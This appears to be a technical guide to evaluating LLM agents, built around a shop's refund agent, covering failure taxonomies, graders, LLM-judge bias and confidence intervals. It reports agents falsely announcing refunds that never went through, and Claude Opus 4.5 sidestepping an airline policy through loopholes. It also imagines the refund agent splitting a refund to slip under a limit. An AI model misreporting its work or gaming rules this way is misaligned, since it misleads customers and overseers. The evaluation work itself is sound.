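| Loops and early stopping | The agent repeats a failing call until the harness stops it at step 15, or looks up the order, promises to take care of it, and ends there |
| Lost context | The harness has dropped the message about the one broken mug |
| Errors that spread from an early step | A misread delivery date leads to a wrong refusal and then to a wrong note for staff |
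| Acting when it should refuse or hand over | The agent pays the 140-dollar refund itself |

The best evidence on how often these failures occur in an agent like the shop's comes from *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators read 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including 39 in which GPT-4o failed a retail task from τ-bench. For each run, they marked the first failure from which the agent did not recover and assigned it one of nine causes. In 13 of the 39 retail runs, the agent lacked information from the customer. In 8 it departed from its instructions or plan, in 8 it misread a tool's output, and in 6 it misunderstood what the customer wanted. Of the other four, two involved requests that no tool supported, one involved an invented fact, and one involved a system failure.

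A malformed tool call was not the decisive mistake in any of the retail runs, so checking the format of calls would have caught none of these failures. A valid call can still refund the wrong item. However, these shares won't carry over directly to the shop. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, shows that different models typically fail in different ways. τ-bench also used a language model to play the customers, so the simulated customers may have caused some of the missing information.

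False claims of success are hard to spot because, as *MAESTRO* reports, runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate faults, found that verification failures strongly predicted failed runs. These failures include cases where the agent checked its work and approved a wrong result. Adding "check that the refund went through" to the prompt may therefore not be enough, and the shop still has to query the database itself.

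Husain and Shankar look for agents that hand over too early, too late or without enough context. They also keep recording after the handover until someone has met the customer's need. If the shop's transcripts ended at the handover, the scarf customer's case would look finished, even though a staff member was about to refuse her again based on the wrong date.

Long runs make it harder to tell which mistake caused the failure. In one run from *AgentRx*, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around it. A content filter blocked the run at step 51, and Barke and colleagues' automatic diagnosis listed the filter as the cause instead of the earlier assumption. The first mistake is not always the cause, however. In another run, an agent recovered from an early failure by switching tools, then failed permanently because it used a file path it had invented.

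This complicates Husain and Shankar's advice to record the first failure. The 39 retail runs contained 52 failures, so the first failure was usually the only one. But the 44 runs from Magentic-One, a system of agents for open-ended web and file tasks, contained 295, or almost seven each. The shop can still record the first failure, while developers of longer-running agents would do better to look for the first failure that the agent didn't recover from. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise found that the main problem is often that agents discussing a question keep their wrong answer after receiving corrections or new evidence, rather than the initial mistake.

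Finding the decisive mistake takes time. The annotators needed about 20 minutes for each retail run and 62.5 hours for all 170 runs. Husain and Shankar allow half an hour to read 20 to 50 outputs, or about a minute each, for a minimal check after a significant change. That pace is realistic only because the reader notes one problem per output and doesn't look for its cause. Automated tools can't yet replace careful annotation. With GPT-5, the tool built by Barke and colleagues found the exact step in 42.7% of the retail runs, compared with 29.9% for a plain LLM judge, and named the right cause in 47%.

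### General lists and a product's own list

The best-known research list of failure modes is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 modes in three categories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by much the same method, with experts writing notes on 150 transcripts and grouping the notes.

| Category | Examples of failure modes |
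|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information from another agent |
| Verification | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

An LLM annotator then applied the list to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks.

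To check that different people would apply the labels in the same way, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. The human annotators of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reached 0.88, which is very high, but on only 15 transcripts. The LLM annotator's agreement with humans was 0.77. For the nine causes in *AgentRx*, agreement among three annotators averaged 0.89 on 30 runs. These results show that people can apply a list of failures consistently, but the list can still omit those that matter most to a particular product.

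MAST seems to leave out some failure modes. When Barke and colleagues ran their tool on 1,022 MAST transcripts, it assigned 7.6% of them a cause with no counterpart in MAST, such as a request that no tool supported. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's modes, including the loss of conversation history, did not occur there, but some new ones did. The refund agent works alone, so it can't withhold information from another agent.

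Several of MAST's creators have since developed AdaMAST, a tool that uses language models to derive failure modes from a system's own transcripts instead of relying on a fixed list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lists AdaMAST produced for six domains had an average overlap of 0.14, measured as the number of modes two lists share divided by the number of distinct modes across both. Two lists of 20 modes that shared five would score about that (5/35). The overlap rose to 0.50 when the researchers mapped the modes to broad families. So agents in different domains share general weaknesses, but most of the specific failures that a developer could turn into tests differ by domain.

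Cemri and colleagues had coding agents check their work on 50 software tasks against a list of failure modes. The results support Husain and Shankar's advice that developers build a list from their own transcripts, but the measured advantage over a general list was small.

| Help given to the agent | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | SWE-agent with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 50% |
| Free-text reflection on its own work | – | 60% |
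| MAST | 67.3% | 68% |
| The system's own list | 70.7% | 70% |

The system's own list beat MAST by one task for SWE-agent and by five of 150 sessions for Claude Code. MAST alone was enough for 18 of the 20 points that SWE-agent gained and for half of Claude Code's 6.7. But the experiment tested agents that were correcting themselves, and a developer deciding what to test has a different problem. The shop needs a test for "announces a refund that is still a draft", which isn't in MAST. General lists are more useful as a reminder of what to look for after the first round of notes.

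### Criteria drift

People's standards also shift as they judge a model's outputs, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to staff exactly as the policy requires. The reviewer realizes how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading several conversations.

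Husain and Shankar conclude that developers shouldn't write a detailed rubric (a list of criteria for judging a response) before reading responses, because reviewers who work through a list can overlook anything that isn't on it. They also generally advise against eval-driven development, in which a team writes the tests before the feature, because nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail. They make an exception for rules that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning competitors.

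Anthropic recommends eval-driven development. Its engineers argue that two people who read the same specification may have different ideas about how the agent should handle unusual cases, and that writing test tasks forces them to resolve the difference. The engineers also write tasks that current models mostly fail, so they can quickly see what a new model makes possible.

For the refund agent, each side is right about different criteria. The shop knows before the first trial that a valid claim should produce exactly one refund, in the right amount and within the limits, so it can write those tests immediately. But someone has to read some bad handover messages before the shop knows what a good one looks like.

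Criteria drift creates work even for teams that wait. If the reader adopts a stricter standard for handovers at transcript 40, she has to grade the first 39 again, or her counts will mix two standards. Her standards may also slip, since after reading fifty curt replies she may stop noticing that they are curt. This is another reason to fix the rules about money in advance and leave only criteria such as tone and clarity open to revision.

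### Turning failures into tasks

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It considers that enough because changes to a young product tend to have large effects, which show up even in a small set. Developers can take the tasks from their manual checks, bug reports and support queue, starting with the problems that hurt customers most. Husain and Shankar find that such sets often grow to 100 or more tasks, and they judge the size by whether the set covers every important workflow and known failure.

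Developers usually need to trim a transcript before they can use it as a task. Husain and Shankar look for the simplest input that still fails. If a shopping bot misstates the return policy in the fourth turn of a conversation, they ask it the same question on its own. If it still gets the answer wrong, the length of the conversation isn't the cause, and one question is enough for the test. The mug failure wouldn't show up in a single-question test, because it happens only in long conversations. For failures like this, the developer can replay the real conversation up to the last turn and test what the agent does next.

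The task also needs success criteria clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Everything the grader checks should follow from what the agent has been told. Anthropic found that in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, an agent could fail because a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. To catch such faults, Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, which is a known correct result that passes every grader. For the kettle task, the solution would be to look up the order, create the draft, confirm it and send an accurate reply. If that sequence fails, there is a fault in the task or its grader.

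A test set built only from failures can make an agent overcorrect. When Anthropic's engineers tested web search in its Claude app, they included questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first group, they might have built an agent that searched for almost everything. Similarly, if the shop tests only cases like the coat and the book, an agent that never pays anyone will pass the tests. Each failure case therefore needs a counterpart in which the right behavior is different.

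| Failure mode | Task taken from the failure | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a refund that hasn't gone through | Kettle: the database must contain one refund of 64 dollars | Payment service is down: the reply must not announce a refund |
| Pays although the system prompt forbids it | Coat for 140 dollars: no refund, and the case goes to a person | Coat for 95 dollars: a refund and no handover |
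| Refunds the wrong order | Two orders, one with a toaster: refund the toaster | Both orders include a toaster: ask which one |
| Misreads a tool result | Scarf ordered 35 days ago, delivered 12 days ago: refund it | Scarf delivered 35 days ago: no refund |

The pass rate on such a set doesn't estimate how the agent performs with ordinary customers, because the shop chose the tasks for their difficulty. Husain and Shankar are wary of a perfect score and suggest that a 70% pass rate may indicate a more useful test.

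### Synthetic inputs

A shop that hasn't launched its agent has no failures to study, so it has to make up customer requests. Husain and Shankar warn that just asking a language model for test queries produces generic, repetitive ones. They first define how requests can vary. For the refund agent, the dimensions could be the reason for the return, the amount, the days since delivery and the customer's mood. Someone then writes roughly 20 combinations by hand, such as "damaged, 140 dollars, 12 days, angry". A model adds more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each one into a message. The developer runs these messages through the real system and reads the transcripts as usual.

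In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) found that asking a model for typical test cases exposed few failures. They defined four imaginary moderators with fixed rules about which online comments to allow, then had a model generate comments to test a moderation prompt. When they asked for typical comments, only 3.1% led to a decision that broke the moderator's rules, compared with 49.7% when they asked for comments designed to make the model fail. Their own method, which generates cases that the current prompt leaves unclear, reached 63.5%. It was also better at finding comments on which reasonable policies might differ.

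Those percentages describe the generator, not how often real comments would cause trouble. Husain and Shankar stress that synthetic data can't show how common a failure is in use. They also consider it unreliable for specialized documents such as legal filings, for languages with little training data, and for user groups that models tend to misrepresent. They advise comparing synthetic cases with real ones as soon as these exist.

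### Test sets that grow with the prompt

Lee and Kahng built their method into a tool for developing the prompt and the test set together. The tool proposes a difficult input and shows the model's response. If the response is wrong, the developer writes a sentence explaining why. The tool generates three similar inputs, which the developer labels to see whether the explanation holds beyond the original case. It then suggests a change to the prompt, which the developer can edit or reject. The tool adds all the labeled inputs to the test set, runs the old and new prompts on the whole set, and shows the results side by side.

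To test the tool, Lee and Kahng asked 16 university students with some background in AI to write moderation prompts, once with the full tool and once with a version in which they had to think up their own test inputs. They had up to ten minutes each time. With the full tool, the students built test sets of 14.2 examples on average, and 52% of the examples they added exposed a failure, compared with 7.9 examples and 27% with the other version. Each student then labeled 20 real comments according to the policy they had in mind. Prompts written with the full tool matched those labels better, averaging an F1 score (which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms) of 0.69, compared with 0.56 (p = 0.024).

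The simpler version also lacked the suggested prompt changes, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the growing test set. The students also judged single comments, which is much simpler than following an agent through a series of tool calls. In a simulation with the imaginary moderators, the written explanations and similar inputs seemed to help. One round of revision raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2% with them, but only to 42.8% without them. Over repeated rounds, accuracy peaked at 59.1% in the seventh and then leveled off.

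The shop could work the same way without special software. After the coat failure, someone would write down the reason ("the limit applies even if the customer is upset"), add a few similar requests with different items and amounts, revise the prompt and run every saved task again. After enough rounds, though, the prompt will do well on the saved tasks partly because the shop revised it to fit them. Lee and Kahng avoided this problem by scoring the final prompts on comments that weren't used to write them. The shop can do the same with real requests that it sets aside and never uses to revise the prompt.

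## Deciding whether a run passed

A saved task is useful only if a grader can tell a good run from a bad one. The grader can be code, a language model or a person. All three make mistakes that affect the pass rate, and the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the grader or the agent was wrong.

### Code, LLM judges and people

Code can check anything a fixed rule can decide, such as whether a row exists in a database, which tools the agent called or how many turns a conversation took. It is fast and cheap and returns the same result every time. Its typical error is failing a correct run that takes a form the developer didn't expect. Anthropic recommends using code wherever possible. Husain and Shankar add in their guide on hamel.dev that a direct check of a fact needs no human labels to validate it.

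An LLM judge can assess things that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a note to staff contains what they need to know. It costs more to run than code, it may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and it has only the information the developer puts in its prompt.

Human graders set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive, and their criteria can drift as they read. They also disagree with each other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) analyzes data in which two experts independently labeled the same 84 web-agent runs as successes or failures and agreed on 89.3%.

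The following example shows how the graders work, using the broken mug case from the shop's transcripts reduced to a single message. Order 4502 contains two mugs at 12 dollars each, and one arrived broken. The test database starts with no refunds.

| Grader | The run passes if |
|---|---|
| Database check (code) | The refunds table contains exactly one row: order 4502, 12 dollars |
| Tool-argument check (code) | Every refund draft in the transcript names order 4502 and an amount of at most 12 dollars |
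| LLM judge | The answer is "Yes" to: "Does the reply explain why the shop refunded one mug and not both? Answer Yes, No or Unknown, and quote the sentence you rely on." |

Suppose the agent drafts the right refund but never confirms it, and replies that it has refunded one mug because the other is intact. The tool arguments are correct and the reply explains the decision, so only the database check fails the run. If the agent refunds 12 dollars without giving a reason, only the judge fails the run. If the agent drafts a refund for another customer's order, abandons that draft and then refunds the mug, only the tool-argument check fails the run.

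The judge's prompt follows common advice. Anthropic suggests allowing the answer "Unknown" so that a judge without enough information doesn't have to make one up. Arize, which makes evaluation software, recommends in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* asking the judge for evidence so that a person can check the verdict quickly. Husain and Shankar would show this judge only the reply and the refund record, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse.

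### Grading the outcome or the path

Someone has to decide whether the abandoned draft should count as a failure. The customer got the right refund and nobody lost money, so a grader that checks only the outcome would pass the run.

Anthropic usually favors that approach. Its engineers found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls break too easily, because agents regularly find valid routes the designers didn't anticipate.

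Grading the path is useful because an agent can take a forbidden step and still reach the right result. Suppose the kettle customer states her order number, the price and the delivery date, and the agent refunds 64 dollars without looking anything up. Her details are true, so the database ends up correct, but the agent would also have refunded a customer who made them up.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often successful runs contain violations of this kind. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks four times. An LLM judge then searched the transcripts for problems such as the agent breaking the policy, misstating it, inventing data or claiming actions it hadn't taken. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. Without those runs, pass^4 fell from 18–58% to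 2–24%.

The judge was GPT-5, so these figures include its mistakes. Besides forbidden actions, they include false statements about data or policy, which made up most of Mistral's violations. A shop would still want to know about such statements, because a customer who is told the wrong return period may act on it.

Developers can often test a rule about the agent's steps by adding a task in which breaking the rule leads to the wrong outcome. If a test customer lies about the delivery date, an agent that skips the lookup will pay, and the database check will catch the mistake. To catch a step that doesn't change the result, such as reading another customer's address, the shop has to search the transcript. Checking for one forbidden call is much less brittle than requiring a sequence of calls, because it fails only the runs that contain that call.

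Outcome grading can also reject a solution that the designers didn't foresee, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and the agent was supposed to refuse such requests. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, describes two ways the model got around the rule. It canceled the booking and made a new one, or it upgraded the customer to a cabin class that allowed changes and then moved the flight. Each step complied with the written policy, but the graders counted these runs as failures.

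Anthropic's guide to evals says that the model found a better solution for the user. The system card is more critical, and describes a gap between following the letter of the policy and following its spirit. When Anthropic's testers stated in the policy that every route to a change was ruled out, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic also corrected the airline tests, which raised the model's score from 70.1% to 87.8%, though the corrections covered other faults too.

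The refund agent could do something similar with the 140-dollar coat by issuing two refunds of 70 dollars, each below the limit. The shop presumably meant the limit to apply to the whole order, but its system prompt doesn't say so. Changing the grader can't resolve that ambiguity. The shop has to decide what the rule means and state it in the prompt before counting a split refund as a failure.

### How LLM judges go wrong

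Judges are bad at detecting the refund agent's most common failure, announcing a refund that hasn't gone through. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench by eight model families. In 616 of them (36%), the agent's last message claimed success. Advani then asked five judge models to tell false successes from real ones, using several prompts. Given one of each, the best combination of judge and prompt would rate the false success as less likely to be complete at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise this limit.

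The judges rated runs as more complete when the closing message contained confident phrases, whether or not the action had succeeded. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. But the shop can query the database to catch this failure, so it doesn't need a better judge for it.

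In other cases, the judge detects the problem but the scoring scheme has no category for it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, whose built-in judge scored intent, brand voice and personalization. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic release gate flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. The notes did not trigger the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks and did not use the judge's scores.

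That case supports Husain and Shankar's advice to build a separate judge for each failure mode. A judge that checks only whether the agent announced an unconfirmed refund can record that failure in its verdict. Someone must still use the verdict when deciding whether to release.

Verdicts also vary between runs of the same judge and between different judges. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict across all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts from the same judge matched 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, while verdicts from different judge models matched 76% of the time. Replacing the judge can therefore change more verdicts than rerunning it.

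A developer can reduce random variation by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, but this won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its ratings exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA-3-8B's ratings matched human ratings less closely.

Length influences judges too. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose a model was correlated at 0.87 with the raw length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human raters, so people evidently meant more by "verbose" than the number of words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the effect of length differs between model families, so a remedy that works for one vendor's judge may not work for another's. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also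 reports a preference for the first of two answers. The mug judge avoids that bias because it reads one reply at a time.

Other results are more encouraging. On *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, people and the judge disagreed on 148 individual criteria. The judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so it didn't lean strongly either way. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs from six benchmarks, and the best judge for each benchmark was right in 88% to 99% of cases. Some judges marked successful runs as failures because they relied too much on the last screenshot or because the change didn't show on the screen. Because results vary this much, the shop can't tell from published figures how good its own judge is.

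### Checking a judge against human labels

To find out, the shop needs runs that a person has graded. Husain and Shankar recommend having a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples as pass or fail for each failure mode. The developer then splits them into three sets.

| Set | Share of examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | Examples that may appear in the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | Comparing verdicts with labels and revising the judge, as often as necessary |
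| Test | 40–45% | One final check after all revisions |

The shop must not use the test set to make the revisions, for the same reason that it sets aside real requests when it revises the agent's own prompt.

Reading the cases where the judge and the expert disagree often reveals problems that better wording wouldn't fix. The judge may not have seen the refund record, or the expert may have mislabeled a run. If the expert hesitates over whether "we've refunded the damaged item" counts as an explanation, the shop hasn't yet defined what an explanation must include.

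Two rates describe the judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good runs that it passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad runs that it fails. (Husain and Shankar treat a failure as the positive case, so their TPR is the TNR here.) To estimate these rates, Husain and Shankar suggest having 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the two sets.

Raw agreement, the share of all runs on which the judge and the expert agree, is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose 95 of 100 runs are good. A judge that passes everything agrees with the expert on 95% of them but never catches a failure. A judge with a TPR and a TNR of 90% agrees on only 90% of runs, although it catches nine in ten failures. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges had TNRs below 25%, meaning they missed more than three-quarters of failures.

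### Correcting the pass rate

Once the shop knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the pass rate for those errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let θ be the share of runs that are really good. The judge passes good runs at the rate TPR and wrongly passes bad ones at the rate 1 − TNR, so the share it passes is

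observed = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

observed = θ × (TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR

and solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 850 of 1,000 runs, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.50. The corrected pass rate is (0.85 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1), or 0.35/0.45, which is about 78%. This matches the judge's count, since it would pass about 739 of 778 good runs and 111 of 222 bad ones, for a total of 850.

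With these error rates, the observed pass rate is too high if the true rate is below 91% and too low if it is above. An agent that was right 99% of the time would score 94.6%. The judge also shrinks differences. If the shop raised its agent's true pass rate by 10 points, the observed rate would rise by only 4.5 points.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of TPR and TNR. If those estimates came from 40 good and 40 bad runs, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval (a range that should contain the true value in 95% of such experiments) of about 65% to 98%. A person who labeled 80 randomly chosen runs and found 78% of them good could report an interval of roughly 69% to 87% without using a judge.

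So in this example, using the judge makes the estimate of the pass rate worse, though the judge can still pick out suspicious runs for someone to read. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For all seven judges they assessed, human labels alone gave the more precise estimate. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge to help.

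The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, so its estimates become unstable as that value approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a value of 0.09 when Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's answers to biology questions. The confidence interval included zero, the value for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is right.

### Reusing old labels on a new version

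A judge's error rates, measured on one version of an agent, apply to later versions only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on each. Teams will be tempted to reuse the old rates anyway because labeling is tedious. Li tested this reuse with 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, comparing three judges' verdicts with the results of running the software's tests. Without correction, the judges misjudged the difference between two versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting with the old version's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points.

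The correction failed because the judges wrongly accepted more failed work from stronger agents, even on the same tasks. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another harness, OpenHands. If the shop switches to a better model, its judge may therefore miss more of the remaining failures, which would make the old TNR too high. In Fiedler's biology test, a correction shared between two models even ranked the less accurate one higher, with apparent confidence.

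Which of two agents looks better can also depend on what the judge rewards. In Li's data from τ-bench, one customer-service agent scored nine points higher than another, but one of the judges preferred the lower-scoring agent. That judge penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark's grader ignored, so it was partly grading how the agents did the task rather than the outcome, which the benchmark graded.

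Li recommends having people label current runs from both versions on the same tasks. The judge's verdicts add little to those labels. With 80 labeled tasks, they narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%. To choose between two versions of the refund agent, the shop would do better to put its effort into labels and code checks than into a more elaborate correction.

### When the grader or the harness is at fault

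Faults in code graders can distort a score just as much. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains how the score rose to 95% without any change to the model.

| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original harness and graders | 42% |
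| Claude Code replaces the original harness | 78% |
| The creators accept eight correct answers that the graders had rejected, and drop one impossible task | 95% |

The harness accounts for 36 of the 53 points and the grading and task faults for 17. Some of the grading faults occurred because the range of accepted answers was too narrow. The creators had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range contained only that number, and the graders rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Other tasks were vague enough that a reasonable interpretation counted as wrong. The dropped task depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

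These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to trigger them. The creators reviewed Opus 4.5's answers by hand, so its 95% isn't directly comparable with older models' automatic scores. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in the new harness, Claude Code, than in the original one.

A fault in the harness can also give a false impression of progress. Arize recounts how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, compared two models on an eval of an AI data analyst and found that the newer one scored nine points higher. He was about to report the gain to the company's researchers when he read the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns, and these happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much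 of the gain disappeared.

The refund agent's tests could go wrong in a similar way. For the scarf delivered 35 days ago, the right outcome is no refund. An agent that crashes on the first message also leaves the database without a refund, so the database check alone would pass it. *CORE-Bench is solved* mentions a real case in which τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. The shop can find such gaps by running its graders on runs it knows are bad, including an empty one and the original kettle transcript, and checking that each fails.

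### Pass or fail, or a score

A grader can mark a run pass or fail, or rate it on a scale such as 1 to 5. Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they tend to choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. Detecting a change in average ratings also takes more examples. If a weekly score rises from 3.2 to 3.7, the team may be pleased without knowing what improved for customers.

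The objection to a single pass-or-fail verdict is that it discards information. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. If both are simply marked as failures, the developer can't tell which agent is closer to working.

Husain and Shankar answer most of this objection by dividing the task into several pass-or-fail checks. A grader can record that a reply contained four of the five expected facts instead of rating its accuracy from 1 to 5. They combine the checks into a pass-all rate, the share of runs that pass every check, and keep the separate results to show where runs fail.

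Partial credit helps developers find what to fix, but it can mislead a team deciding whether to release. The kettle run might earn three points out of four even though no refund went through. The customer is worse off than if the agent had told her it couldn't help, because she now thinks her money is on its way. For the same reason, Cao and colleagues disqualify a run that breaks a rule, however good its other results are.

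A pass-all rate accumulates the graders' errors. If a run has to satisfy ten judges, each of which wrongly fails 2% of good runs, and their errors are independent, a perfect agent will pass only 82% of the time. The shop should therefore limit its release criteria to failures it can't tolerate, check them with code where possible, and report softer qualities such as tone separately.

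## Telling a real difference from chance

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score varies between runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using 12 setups that combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each setup ten times. The best and worst runs of a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores varied even at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file for the faulty code and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

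The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, was about 1.5 points in the median setup. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so on a smaller set of 50 similar tasks it would be higher, at about 5 points. If the refund agent passes 39 of 50 tasks on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, the 6-point difference gives the shop no reason to think that anything has changed.

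### What one score can support

The usual 95% confidence interval for a pass rate p on n independent tasks is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one. If the refund agent passes 40 of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 11 points. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

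Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) to AI researchers, mainly for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that these intervals are too narrow for small sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when an agent passes or fails every task. An agent that passes 20 out of 20 tasks gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its true pass rate is certain to be 100%.

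Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can compute. It gives 67% to 89% for 40 passes out of 50, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. They advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing results from the sample. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also advises against it for sets of fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for sets of fewer than 15. The shop's test sets are small enough for these warnings to apply.

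A test with no failures needs a different calculation. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 100 trials, that chance is about 5% when f is 3%, so a shop that sees no failures still can't rule out a 3% failure rate, which would affect six of its 200 customers a day. The same formula gives the number of trials needed to support a claim about the failure rate.

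| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These numbers apply only if the trials are independent. To make a claim about refund requests in general, the shop would need to test the agent on 299 different requests drawn at random, because 299 trials of the kettle task would show only that the agent can handle that task.

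### Ten trials on each of 20 tasks

Suppose the shop has only 20 tasks, runs each ten times, and sees 160 passes. Treating these as 200 independent results would give an interval of plus or minus 6 points. But trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, because some tasks are harder than others. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up each task's deviations from the average before squaring them:

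SE = √(Σ (sum of a task's deviations)²) / number of trials

| Number of tasks | Passes on each | Sum of deviations from 0.8 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 10 | +2 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 of 10 | −4 | 16 |

The squares add up to 10 × 4 + 5 × 16 = 120, so the standard error is √120/200, or 5.5 points, and the interval is plus or minus 11 points. The 200 trials are about as informative as 50 tasks with one trial each.

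Related tasks form clusters too. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. If the shop writes ten versions of the coat request after seeing that failure, it should treat them as one cluster.

More trials reduce only part of the uncertainty. With n tasks and K trials of each, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

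(variance between tasks + variance between trials / K) / n

In the example, even unlimited trials of the same 20 tasks would leave an interval of about plus or minus 10 points. Splitting the 200 trials across 50 tasks, with four trials each, would narrow it to about 8, and running 200 different tasks once each would narrow it to about 6.

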